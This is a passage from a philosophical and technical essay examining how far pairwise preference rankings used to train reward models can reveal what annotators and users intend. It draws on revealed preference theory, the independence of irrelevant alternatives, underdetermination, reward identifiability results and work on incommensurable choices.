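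A related dispute is about whether revealed preferences can explain choices. If a preference is only a pattern of choices, then "she chose the falafel because she preferred it" seems to mean that she chose it because she chose it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that explanations do not have to cite causes and can work by unifying many facts. This may be a good defence of economics, but it may not extend to intentions, which are supposed to help cause actions.

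Guala rejects both sides. He thinks preferences are dispositions, like fragility. Someone can know that a vase is fragile without knowing what makes it break. In one example, Tony fell ill after eating pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since, first because of a gut feeling, then after thinking about it, and finally out of habit. The same preference explains all three refusals, though a different process produced each. Hausman grants that preferences work this way in committees, animals and robots, and limits his own view to people.

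Guala's account seems to fit reward models well. The labels may come from many people, or partly from AI models, and a reward model can predict them without anyone knowing how the labellers decided. But intentions are part of how labellers decide, so the labels can be predicted without accounting for intentions.

Erik Angner objects to Hausman that economists need no explicit definition of preference. Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, denies that preferences in economics are total comparative evaluations, though he allows that Hausman has described a useful model of the theory. He argues that nobody does the enormous amount of weighing that such evaluations would require. Hausman replies that he never thought anyone did. He treats complete and transitive rankings as an idealisation that works tolerably well when the options are few and the context is stable, as when someone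 buys a car. Angner also notes that leading post-war economists refused to say what lay behind preferences. Hausman accepts the history but thinks those economists were mistaken.

Angner may be right that economists can manage without a definition of preference. Developers who want only to predict which output people will pick can probably manage without one too. Developers who say that rankings convey what users intend will find this harder, because they are making a claim about what people had in mind when they chose.

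### An annotator is not a shopper

Some of the objections to revealed preference theory are weaker when applied to annotators, because annotators state a judgement and do not buy anything. Suppose a best man asks a model for a wedding toast. Toast A is warm and bland, and toast B tells the story of the couple's disastrous first date. An annotator can't wrongly believe that one of them is unavailable, because both are on the screen and he knows that he can pick either. Developers can also ask about things that nobody gets to choose, which Samuelson's method could not do, such as which toast would please the couple more or which is closer to what the best man had in mind.

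Annotators can still be wrong about what they are choosing. Beck repeats Thoma's example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado. Hausman's remark about Amy also applies, because a developer who treats a ranking as a statement has to assume that the annotator was trying to answer the question. A shopper has some reason to take care, since she pays for what she picks and has to live with it, but an annotator who clicks carelessly may lose nothing unless somebody checks.

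As with voting, the annotator's choice of toast helps predict which retirement speech he would choose only if similar considerations decide both. His reason may well apply to a speech about a colleague if he disliked toast B because it might embarrass the bride, but probably not if he is tired of stories about bad dates.

Commitment may matter even more for annotators than for shoppers, because annotators work under instructions. Suppose an annotator finds toast B much funnier but ranks it lower because he is following guidelines against embarrassing people. His ranking is a poor guide to his own taste, but this could be an advantage for the best man. An annotator committed to serving the user's purpose will sometimes rank an output first even though he doesn't much like it, and his ranking is better evidence of that purpose because he set his own taste aside.

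### Why pairs cannot show menu dependence

Annotators may also be menu-dependent, but a dataset made only of pairs cannot show it. Suppose the model writes a third toast, C, about the groom's ex-girlfriend. An annotator who sees only A and B might pick A, because B seems risky. With C on the screen as well, B might look like a reasonable compromise, and he might pick it:

$$\text{choice from } \{A, B\} = A, \qquad \text{choice from } \{A, B, C\} = B$$

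To detect this reversal, a developer needs to see the annotator choose from two different menus that both contain A and B. A dataset of pairs has only one such menu, A and B alone, so finding no reversals in it is not evidence that annotators' preferences are independent of the menu.

Pairs can show other kinds of inconsistency. An annotator may choose A over B one day and B over A the next, or his choices may form a cycle like the car buyer's. A cycle could mean that his opinion of an output depends on what he compares it with. But it could equally come from a shortcut, inattention or mixing several annotators' choices, and the labels would not distinguish these causes.

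The InstructGPT annotators did see longer menus, but the researchers split their rankings into pairs. If an annotator ranked B above A because C was on the same screen, the resulting pair would look the same as one from an annotator who preferred B to A whatever else was on the screen.

### How a third option can reverse the scores

Pairs have one clear advantage, which comes from the formula that developers use to fit the scores. The Bradley–Terry model extends to longer menus as follows:

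$$P(y \mid \text{menu}) = \frac{e^{r_y}}{\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{menu}} e^{r_j}}$$

Dividing the chance of choosing one output by the chance of choosing another cancels the sum, so the odds between the two don't depend on which other outputs are available. This assumption is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong et al., 2023) argues that the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) does not hold for people's preferences about text, because two texts can say nearly the same thing. In its example, a model has to guess a person's favourite pet, and half the population prefers dogs and half cats. Offered "dog" and "cat", people split evenly. If "feline" is added, IIA implies that a third will choose each word. But the new word doesn't change how many people prefer dogs, so "dog" should keep its half while "cat" and "feline" share the rest.

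They then show that this mistake can reverse what a model learns. Suppose 60% of people prefer concise explanations and 40% prefer verbose ones, and that nobody cares which concise or which verbose explanation they get. The fitted scores depend on what the menu contains:

| Menu | Share choosing each output | Which kind scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| One concise, one verbose | 60%, 40% | Concise, by 0.41 |
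| Two concise, one verbose | 30%, 30%, 40% | Verbose, by 0.29 |

On the longer menu, people who like concise explanations split their choices between two of them, so the verbose one comes out ahead. No one is menu-dependent in Sen's sense, since each person wants the same kind of explanation on both menus. The scores reverse because the developer put different outputs side by side.

Xu and colleagues prove that, in a simple model with enough data, training on menus of three or more goes wrong if the share of people who prefer concise outputs is smaller than the average share of concise outputs on menus that contain both kinds. A mixed pair is always half concise, so training on pairs avoids this failure whenever most people prefer concise outputs. In their simulations, the starting model wrote concise messages 80% of the time. Mixed menus of four would then be about 66% concise on average,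 which is more than the 60% of people who prefer concise messages, so the trained model would learn to be verbose. Oddly, the failure is more likely when the starting model already tends to produce what most people want.

One remedy they mention is to turn each choice from a longer menu into several pairs. Whether this works depends on what annotators report. On the menu with two concise outputs and one verbose one, the verbose output wins about 57% of its comparisons with concise ones if annotators name only their favourite and the developer counts it as beating the other two. If annotators rank all three, it wins 40%, which is correct. The InstructGPT researchers collected full rankings, so their method should avoid this error.

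Pairs do not protect every training method. Xu and colleagues also studied inclusive learning, which aims to make a model's outputs as varied as people's preferences. In the example, the model should be concise 60% of the time. But the method fits the odds between individual messages, so the result depends on how many messages of each kind there are. With 10 concise messages and *M* verbose ones, the trained model is concise with this probability:

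$$P(\text{concise}) = \frac{15}{15 + M}$$

With 10 verbose messages as well, this method gives the intended 60%. With 100, it gives 13%, though nobody's preferences have changed. There are usually more ways to word a long message than a short one, so the researchers suspect that the method would push real language models towards long outputs. They tested only simple models with two kinds of message, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

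### The reasons behind a preference

Some critics think a score is the wrong thing to learn, even if better menus and formulas produce it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a model that learns only the preferences is unlikely to extend them to new cases in ways people would endorse.

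Their argument depends on a distinction between thin and thick concepts. "Better" is thin, because calling toast A better than toast B doesn't describe either of them. "Tactless" is thick, because it both describes and evaluates. A friend who calls toast B tactless has told the best man roughly what is wrong with it and how he might fix it. She has also given him some idea of what to avoid in a retirement speech. If she had said only that she preferred toast A, he would have had to guess what was wrong with toast B.

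Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately under each concept that matters, such as humour, tact and warmth. She then weighs these evaluations against each other, if she can, and finally decides. The label from a pairwise comparison records only the decision.

A defender of preferences can reply that a score may have all of this inside it. For the toasts, it might be a weighted sum:

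$$r = w_1 \cdot \text{humour} + w_2 \cdot \text{tact} + w_3 \cdot \text{warmth}$$

The score is then a weighted sum of the annotator's reasons, and with enough comparisons a reward model might learn both the reasons and their weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that this view has considerable merit. They answer, in part, that using a sum assumes people can always trade one value against another, and that even when they can, the weights do not explain why tact should count for twice as much as humour.

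Their other answer is that a model can measure a text's length from the text alone, but needs more information to apply an evaluative concept. Whether a research paper is novel depends on what other researchers already know. Whether an action is helpful depends on the goals of the person being helped, so judging helpfulness requires estimating those goals first. An annotator who sincerely ranks toasts by how much they would help the best man has therefore formed a view about what he intends.

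The defender has a better reply, which draws on a point Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves make. Language models seem to learn from text roughly how people use words such as "helpful", and may approximate the meaning of many evaluative concepts. A reward model built from a language model could therefore estimate the best man's purpose, judge each toast against it and then output a single number. The labels would only need to steer it towards concepts it had already learned.

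This seems a good answer to the objection that a score is too simple to reflect reasons. It is less convincing on whether the score would reflect the right reasons, since someone could choose toast A over toast B because they like blandness or because they care about tact.

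## Why one set of rankings fits several intentions

When one choice leaves an annotator's reason unclear, a developer can collect more choices and check which reasons fit all of them. Usually several still fit. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the same data fit several incompatible hypotheses. Extra comparisons can reduce it, but how much depends on which outputs the developer pairs.

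### Four comparisons

Suppose a school librarian is preparing a display on the history of vaccination. She asks a model factual questions and ranks the outputs herself, so nobody has to guess what she wants. Her first three choices are:

| Pair | Output she prefers | Output she rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 words, 2 sources | 180 words, no sources |
| 2 | 90 words, 3 sources | 200 words, 1 source |
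| 3 | 40 words, 1 source | 150 words, no sources |

"Be brief" predicts all three choices, and so does "cite sources". To see what else would fit, suppose that she scores outputs by a weighted sum, where *a* is how much she minds an extra 100 words and *b* is how much she values a source:

$$r = -a \cdot \frac{\text{words}}{100} + b \cdot \text{sources}$$

The three choices could come from any librarian who prefers shorter outputs, values sources, or both. They could also come from one who wants brevity and dislikes each source as much as 50 extra words, because the outputs she preferred were much shorter.

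A fourth pair separates the two simple aims. One output has 160 words and three sources, and the other has 50 words and none. She picks the longer one. Unless she made a mistake, 3*b* must be greater than 1.1*a*, so a source is worth more than about 37 words to her. This rules out "be brief" but leaves "cite sources" and every mixture of the two in which a source is worth more than that.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes this narrowing geometrically. When the score is a weighted sum, each comparison cuts the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side. In the paper's example, a robot must cross a room with a rug, and a person prefers a path around the rug to a path over it. This rules out all weights that make going over the rug good. But both paths end at the robot's goal, so the comparison doesn't show whether reaching the goal matters.

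The librarian's pairs have a similar gap. Suppose every source in them is real and supports the claim it follows. Her choices then fit both the aim of having real support for each claim and the aim of having references on display. A thousand more such pairs would not distinguish the two aims, because they lead to different choices only when the model invents a reference. A pair containing an invented reference could distinguish them, if she noticed it. The remaining aims might still differ on something else, such as whether a source counts if her pupils cannot open it, and no finite list of pairs covers every difference that might matter.

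### Extending a rule from examples

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a general version of this problem in the 1950s. Suppose that every emerald anyone has examined is green. A thing is "grue" if it is examined before 2050 and green, or not examined before 2050 and blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two claims predict different colours for emeralds first examined in 2050 or later. Nobody expects those emeralds to be blue, but the observations alone do not explain why.

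The librarian's choices in all four pairs likewise fit both "cite real sources" and "cite real sources about vaccines and invent them about everything else", even though the second aim is absurd.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* describes Saul Kripke's 1982 puzzle about meaning. Someone who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57 works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" he always meant "quaddition", which gives the same results as addition for smaller numbers and 5 for everything else. All his past sums fit both rules, but if he meant quaddition, he should have answered 5.

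Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about this person makes it true that he meant addition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptic is attacking the view that what a speaker meant by a word in the past determines how to use it correctly in future. The paper *The Rule-Following Considerations* calls it indisputable that neither past use nor conscious experience, nor the two combined, could be that fact. Philosophers disagree more about dispositions, which are how the person *would* answer if asked. Two of the sceptic's objections, according to the encyclopedia article *Rule Following*, are that dispositions are finite while a rule can cover unlimited new cases, and that dispositions sometimes fail to match the rule.

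A developer faces Goodman's problem when guessing how the librarian would extend her choices. Kripke's problem is that there may be nothing to guess. If the librarian has never thought about sources in translation, she may have no intention about them yet, and further rankings could not uncover one. The objection about mismatch also applies, because even a complete record of how she would rank every possible pair would include her mistakes, and a developer would still have to decide which choices were mistaken.

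Both puzzles apply equally to example answers and labelled photographs, and people also have to interpret written rules, so neither puzzle is a special objection to rankings. Since people do learn from examples, the puzzles show only that they must be relying on something else as well.

### Different reasons for the same choices

In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, Dietrich and List (2016) give a formal account of how this happens with choices. In their model, a person sees each option as a bundle of properties, only some of which motivate her in a given setting. She picks the option whose motivating properties she ranks highest. In a supermarket, for example, she may care whether a yoghurt is low in fat but not whether its label has an even number of letters.

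Two of their characters choose fruit from a basket at a dinner party. Bonnie always takes one of the largest fruits. Pauline, out of politeness, avoids taking the last fruit of any kind and takes the largest of the rest. If the basket holds at least two of every kind, they choose alike. If it holds two small apples and one big banana, Bonnie takes the banana and Pauline takes an apple. Someone who had only watched them choose from baskets with at least two of every kind could not have predicted this difference.

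Dietrich and List note that the same choices can have several explanations of this sort, which may predict different choices in new settings. They also show that if an explanation may appeal to any property, every possible pattern of choices has one, so finding one is trivial. An economist therefore has to decide beforehand which properties are psychologically plausible. To choose among the remaining explanations, they suggest favouring properties that observably affect choices, favouring simpler explanations, and using other evidence, such as what people say about their reasons. It can be unclear which explanation is simpler, since one may use few motives that change with the setting and another may use more motives that stay the same.

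The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a related difficulty in *Dietrich and List on reasons*. If you prefer coffee to peppermint tea for the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones, an explanation that mentions only cup colour predicts your choice as well as one that mentions taste. Schwarz suggests that Dietrich and List could define a motivating property as one that is a reason for the person's preference, but then they could not use motivating properties to explain what a reason is.

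Brevity may have played the same role in the librarian's first three pairs as the red cup. Swapping the cups would settle the matter, as her fourth pair did for brevity, but people would think to do this only if they already suspected that the cups mattered.

### What unlimited comparisons would determine

One source of ambiguity would remain even if annotators compared every pair of outputs millions of times. Because only differences between scores matter, a developer can add any number *c*(*x*) to the scores of all outputs for a request *x*, and a different number for another request, without changing a single prediction:

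$$[r(x,y) + c(x)] - [r(x,y') + c(x)] = r(x,y) - r(x,y')$$

If the best answer about vaccines scores 8 and the best answer about smallpox scores 3, the vaccine answer is not necessarily better, and neither is necessarily good enough to display on a wall.

This does no harm in the usual form of training. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, give the formula for the model that best balances a high score against staying close to its starting point. It multiplies the starting probability of each output by an amount that depends on its score:

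$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

Here π₀ is the starting model and β sets how strongly training keeps the trained model close to it. Adding *c*(*x*) to the score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount, so the trained model is unchanged. The ambiguity would matter if a developer compared the score with a fixed threshold, for example by having the model decline to answer whenever its best output scored below 5.

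Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, ask what the data determine without assuming that hidden scores exist. Their answer is what they call a conditional preference distribution. For each request and each pair of outputs that annotators compared, it gives the probability that one wins:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{\text{how often } A \text{ beats } B}{\text{how often } A \text{ beats } B + \text{how often } B \text{ beats } A}$$

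If annotators compare two outputs 100 times and the first wins 75 times, the estimated probability that the first wins is 0.75. The distribution is undefined for pairs that nobody compares.

Scores can represent this distribution exactly only if each output can be assigned a positive number *h* so that the odds between any two compared outputs equal the ratio of their numbers. Each output's score is then the logarithm of its *h*. This means the odds must multiply, so if output A beats B by 3 to 1 and B beats C by 2 to 1, A must beat C by 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. If annotators instead pick A over C 60% of the time, no set of scores fits all three results exactly.

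Pukdee and colleagues prove that scores always work if the winning and losing outputs for each request come independently from two separate sources, such as a good generator and a bad one. An output's score is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the good source is to produce it than the bad one. They warn that scores may not work when developers create the winning output by editing the losing one, because the two are then closely related.

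When no scores fit the preferences exactly, training finds the scores whose predictions come closest on the pairs in the data. To check this, Pukdee and colleagues simulated two sets of preferences with the same best-fitting scores, one that scores could represent and one that they could not. With about 131,000 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the first set and 6.6 for the second, though the fitted scores were approaching the same values. A developer who saw only the scores could not tell which set of preferences had produced them.

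The distribution also limits what any training method could learn from comparisons alone. If librarians who want real support and librarians who want references on display make the same choices on every compared pair, the distribution is the same for both groups, and no algorithm could use the comparisons to distinguish them.

### Rewards for a series of steps

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions comparisons cannot tell apart when a task takes many steps, as when a robot moves through a building. People compare whole sequences of steps, and the reward of a sequence is the sum of the rewards for its steps, with later ones discounted by a factor γ. Suppose that someone gives every state *s* of the world an arbitrary value Φ(*s*) and changes the reward for each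 step from *s* to *s′* by this amount:

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole sequence, these changes cancel except at the start, so the total shifts by −Φ(*s*₀), where *s*₀ is the starting state. If Φ is the same for all starting states, every total shifts equally and no comparison changes. If people compare only sequences with the same start, Φ can differ between starting states, and the shift corresponds to *c*(*x*) in the previous formulas. So comparisons of whole sequences cannot determine how much credit each step deserves.

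Annotators who make mistakes can provide more information than annotators who never do. If mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry pattern, a 73% win rate indicates a small gap in reward and a 95% rate a larger one. Annotators who always pick the better sequence reveal only the order. Rewards of 10, 9 and 0 for three outcomes give the same order as 10, 1 and 0, but can lead to different decisions under uncertainty. An even chance of the best or worst outcome is worth 5, so it is worse than the middle outcome under the first set of rewards and better under the second. Skalse and colleagues stress that the advantage of noisy choices depends heavily on unlimited data and on the exact form of the mistakes.

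Skalse and colleagues also found that comparisons don't determine the rewards for steps that were impossible in the environment where people made the comparisons. If those steps become possible after training, their learned rewards depend mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies. They modelled sequential tasks with a finite number of states, which is simpler than a chat model answering unfamiliar requests, but the invented references pose a similar problem.

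### Goals and mistakes

All of these results assume that annotators tend to pick what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*). Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the person wants.

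Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. One of the simplest explanations is that the person wants exactly whatever she does at each moment and never makes a mistake. For any sensible explanation, there is also one about as simple in which she wants the opposite and always chooses wrongly. They also argue, less formally, that the sensible explanation is probably more complex than the silly ones, because it has to include a lot of detail about human biases. Their results depend on using a reasonable programming language, and nobody has precisely defined what counts as reasonable.

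They were writing about observed behaviour in general, but the mirror image is easy to build for rankings. Multiply the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by a number β that measures how reliably the annotator picks the better output. Reversing the sign of β and of every score leaves the prediction as it was:

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,[r_A - r_B]\big) = \sigma\big((-\beta)\,[(-r_A) - (-r_B)]\big)$$

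No ranking could distinguish a librarian who likes sources from one who hates them but reliably picks the wrong output. Developers rule out the second possibility by assuming that β is positive.

Ordinary biases can make it hard to tell what an annotator wants from his rankings. Suppose he often picks the longer of two outputs. He may want detail, or he may be skimming and taking length as a sign of care. The model should write more only if he wants detail, but more of his rankings under the same conditions would fit both explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what people want requires "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake, which observation alone cannot supply. They do not think this is hopeless, since people often agree about when someone else is being irrational and so must share some of these assumptions.

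### How background knowledge, queries and messages help

A defender of rankings can accept all of this and reply that nobody learns from rankings alone. Jeon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to combine each choice with what the learner already believed.

If two aims predict the choices equally well, the choices don't change the odds between them, but those odds may already favour the intended aim. Suppose that 99 in every 100 people who want sources want real ones. The librarian's four choices don't distinguish real support from references for show, but the odds are still 99 to 1 in favour of real support. Absurd aims, such as inventing sources about everything except vaccines, start with almost no probability. A language model's earlier training on text could supply these starting odds, so the rankings would be needed only to distinguish between a few plausible aims.

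Well-chosen comparisons can then resolve much of the remaining ambiguity. Han and colleagues propose generating many outputs for each request, which is cheap, and paying people to label only the most informative pairs. In their experiments, which included film reviews and conversations with an assistant, this method made better use of a fixed number of labels than common ways of choosing pairs.

Pukdee and colleagues found that what the pairs cover also matters on real data. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests, using another reward model's rankings as the correct answers. Models trained on two safety-focused datasets agreed with that model 74% and 75% of the time. Agreement rose to 78% for a model trained on SHP, whose pairs better covered the differences in the test, and to 82%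 for one trained on UltraFeedback itself.

Other kinds of feedback can also fill gaps. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most useful feedback when the robot knew little, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data reduces ambiguity when each can distinguish rewards that the other cannot. They caution that most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, and suggest collecting data from several environments.

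The defender's most interesting argument is that a choice can be a deliberate message. Jeon and colleagues give the example of telling a robot "Do not go into the water". Standing still would obey the instruction, but a person who wanted that would have said so. The robot can therefore learn from what the person could have said but didn't.

The same reasoning could apply to comparisons if the librarian chose which ones to show. Suppose she wants brevity, sources or both, and that all three are equally likely. She can teach the model with one of these examples:

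- a short sourced output beating a long unsourced one, which fits all three aims;
- a long sourced output beating a short unsourced one, which fits only "cite sources";
- a short unsourced output beating a long sourced one, which fits only "be brief".

Taken literally, the first example leaves each aim with a probability of one third. But a librarian who wanted only sources had a clearer example available. Suppose she picks examples in proportion to how likely a literal-minded listener would be to understand her. She would then use the first example a quarter of the time if she wanted only sources, a quarter of the time if she wanted only brevity, and always if she wanted both. A listener who knows this can work out how likely it is that she wants both:

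$$P(\text{both} \mid \text{first example}) = \frac{1}{1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14} = \tfrac23$$

The probability doubles from one third to two thirds because the listener assumes she chose the example to make a point. People presumably learn from each other's examples in much the same way. If the librarian shows a new assistant three good labels, the assistant will assume she picked them for a reason and won't consider the number of letters as a possible one.

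### What the reply assumes

The reply shows that rankings can help identify an intention when the learner already has a lot of information, but this depends on that information being right about the particular user. If most people who ask for sources want a few links, a model that starts from this assumption may misinterpret a request from a librarian who wants to check every claim, and rankings that fit both aims will not correct the mistake.

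Developers must also think of the possible aims before they can choose comparisons that distinguish them. Han and colleagues' method selects the pairs that best help estimate the parameters of a given preference model. If that model cannot represent whether a reference is real, the method does not favor pairs that would test this.

Treating comparisons as messages requires even more. Annotators usually do not choose the pairs, so they cannot pick a clearer example to make a point. Jeon and colleagues model an ordinary comparison as a noisy choice between the two options shown, as does the standard Bradley–Terry loss. They treat feedback as a message only for language and for cases where people choose what kind of feedback to give. An annotator could still choose answers to teach the model, but a developer who wrongly assumed this would infer too much from those choices. Jeon and colleagues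 warn that a robot with a wrong model of people may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

Armstrong and Mindermann said a learner would need assumptions like these. Many are reasonable, and people rely on similar ones every day. But if a model correctly infers what the librarian wants from four rankings, the inference may depend more on information the model already had than on the rankings.

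### When the remaining ambiguity does no harm

A developer often does not need to know exactly what someone intends. According to Skalse and colleagues, ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. By this standard, ambiguity about the number *c*(*x*) is harmless in ordinary training but not when applying a pass mark. If the librarian's model could produce only genuine references, the same outputs would serve her whether she wanted real support or references on display.

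This ambiguity can stop being harmless when the model is used differently. A developer who gives the model a new search tool, or lets it answer without one, may make invented references possible for the first time. Training can have the same effect because it makes high-scoring outputs more common. If the reward model gives higher scores to outputs with more references, the language model may start producing more references than it can support. The two aims would then lead to different rankings of outputs that were too rare for the librarian to have compared.

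## What single-case, forced choices leave out

Well-chosen pairs can separate many intentions that earlier pairs didn't tell apart. But each pair shows two outputs for a single request, while some intentions concern many requests at once. The annotator also usually has to pick one output, even when they have no preference.

### Demands on a whole pattern

Suppose a head teacher uses a model to write a profile of one pupil for each issue of the school newsletter, which comes out in autumn and spring. For each issue, the model drafts one profile of an athlete and one of a musician, both well written. She wants both groups to appear during the year. That aim alone doesn't tell her which autumn draft is better, because the answer depends on the spring issue:

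| Spring profile | Autumn draft that gets both groups in |
|---|---|
| Athlete | Musician |
| Musician | Athlete |

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, give a formal account of such aims. In their model, a person judges whole decision rules, and a decision rule fixes an output for every possible request. She has several priorities. Each priority ranks all the rules from best to worst and has a weight for how much it matters to her. To find what priority *j* implies for one request *x*, take a rule *F*, keep its outputs for all other requests, and change only its output for *x*:

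$$\Delta_j^F = u_j(F_{x \to A}) - u_j(F_{x \to B})$$

Here *u*ⱼ measures how good a rule is by that priority. If the difference is the same whatever the rule does elsewhere, the priority is perfectly separable. "Keep profiles under 200 words" is one example, since the spring issue doesn't affect whether the autumn draft is short enough. A priority is inseparable if *A* is better given some outputs elsewhere and *B* is better given others. It is perfectly inseparable if there are equally many cases of each kind and the differences are equal in size. The head teacher's aim is perfectly inseparable. If a year with both groups is worth 1 and any other year 0, an athlete in autumn is better by 1 when spring has a musician and worse by 1 when it has an athlete.

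Equal treatment works the same way. Suppose the model also writes references for Amina and Adam, who have identical records, and the head teacher wants the references to be equally warm. Amina's reference can be glowing or measured, as long as Adam's is equally so. Nobody could tell from Amina's reference alone whether the model had treated them equally. Flanigan and Si show that proportionality, equal treatment and concern for whoever gets least can all be perfectly inseparable.

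### Which priorities vanish and which mislead

To answer a question about one case, a person has to consider everything the rule might do in other cases and combine what her priority implies under each possibility. Flanigan and Si assume that she treats all these possibilities alike, for example by averaging over them, so equal and opposite differences cancel. They prove that someone with a perfectly inseparable priority answers every pair just like someone without it, except perhaps for how noisy the answers are. A developer therefore cannot learn how much the priority matters to her from any number of comparisons, even if the developer already suspects that she has it.

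The loss can be large. Suppose the head teacher gives 90% of the weight to including both groups and 10% to a mild preference for sport. A mixed year is worth 0.95 to her, and a year with two athletes is worth 0.10. But when she compares a single pair, only her preference for sport affects her answer, so she picks the athlete each time. A model that follows her answers will therefore profile two athletes.

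Other inseparable priorities do affect the answers, but in a misleading way. Suppose she wants athletes to have 60% of the profiles and musicians 40%. Flanigan and Si measure how far a rule misses such targets by squaring each group's gap and adding the results:

| Profiles in the year | Penalty |
|---|---|
| One of each | 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 |
| Two athletes | 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 |
| Two musicians | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 |

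If spring has a musician, choosing an athlete for autumn reduces the penalty by 0.70, but if spring has an athlete, choosing a musician for autumn reduces it by 0.30. On average, she therefore leans towards an athlete for autumn, and the same reasoning applies to spring. A learner that scores each issue separately can fit her answers perfectly and still choose two athletes, although one athlete and one musician would be much closer to what she wants.

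Flanigan and Si also prove that Bradley–Terry and similar score models are exactly the special case of their own model in which every priority is perfectly separable and nobody is ever undecided. Outside that case, a person's answers may not fit any set of scores, and a developer could wrongly conclude that the person answered carelessly.

Complete cancellation requires a symmetry that real aims probably rarely have, so distortion seems more common. Real people also may not average. A head teacher who believes that sport always gets the attention might pick the musician every time, and the model would then leave out the athletes. Or she might keep a tally and alternate, and a reward model would learn from her choices that she has no preference. Her aim is lost either way, though the theorem doesn't cover these cases. Flanigan and Si work mainly with small allocation problems, but argue that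 their results apply to language models because the results concern what comparisons can convey. The references a chat model writes for thousands of people also form a pattern, which an annotator can't see when comparing two references for one person.

### Why an annotator may have no answer

Even when a question really is about one case, an annotator may be unable to answer it. Flanigan and Si add up the support that a person's priorities give to output A and, separately, the support they give to output B. If both totals are low, she is indifferent. If both are high and close together, she is in conflict. With invented numbers for three choices between letters to parents:

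| Choice | Support for A | Support for B | Difference | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Kind regards" or "Best wishes" | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 | Indifference |
| Full account of a bullying incident, or one that protects pupils' privacy | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | Conflict |
| Clear letter or garbled letter | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 | Preference for A |

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference. At the noise level in Flanigan and Si's simulations, it predicts that she will pick A 62% of the time in both the first two rows, although she hardly cares about the sign-off and may be very upset by the bullying letter. For the garbled letter, it predicts that she will pick A 98% of the time. In the other 2%, she prefers A but picks B through random error.

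Incomparability is a stricter idea than conflict. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Philosophers test for this by slightly improving one option. Suppose the head teacher has no preference between the two bullying letters, and someone then fixes a clumsy sentence in the fuller one. If the letters had been equally good, the corrected one would now be better, so if she still has no preference, they were not equal. Wang's main example is Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. A slightly more useful role in the war would not have made the choice for him.

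The philosopher Ruth Chang uses the term "parity" for cases where the reasons on each side don't settle the choice because the values behind them can't be weighed precisely against each other. According to Wang, Chang holds that picking arbitrarily is never quite permissible in such cases, and that a machine facing one should stop and wait for a person to decide. Wang replies that stopping would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car, and that tossing a coin between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday is perfectly fine. Chang's proposal seems more workable for a chat model, which can ask the head teacher whether openness or privacy matters more here. But the model would have to recognise that the choice is hard, and forced choices don't show which cases are hard. Wang notes that someone who picks Lisbon may have preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or started with no preference and formed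 one by deliberating.

Wang suggests that a machine could recognise hard choices by using several reward models that weigh the objectives slightly differently, and treating a choice as hard when the models favour different options. Suppose Lisbon scores 8 for cost and 4 for architecture, and Barcelona the reverse. A model that gives cost 55% of the weight picks Lisbon, and one that gives it 45% picks Barcelona. Raising Lisbon's cost score to 8.5 changes neither result, which is right because a small improvement shouldn't settle a hard choice. Wang has not tested the idea, and a developer would still need to find out which weightings a person considers acceptable.

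### What an even split can mean

Suppose 100 annotators each compare the two bullying letters once, and 50 pick each letter. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what a developer can learn from such a result when the choices are forced and anonymous. They prove that it fixes only the average direction of preference. An even split fits at least three situations, which other questions could tell apart:

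| Situation | Same person changes answer when asked again | Declines to choose when allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choice varies at random | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, so all pick by coin | 50% | 100% |

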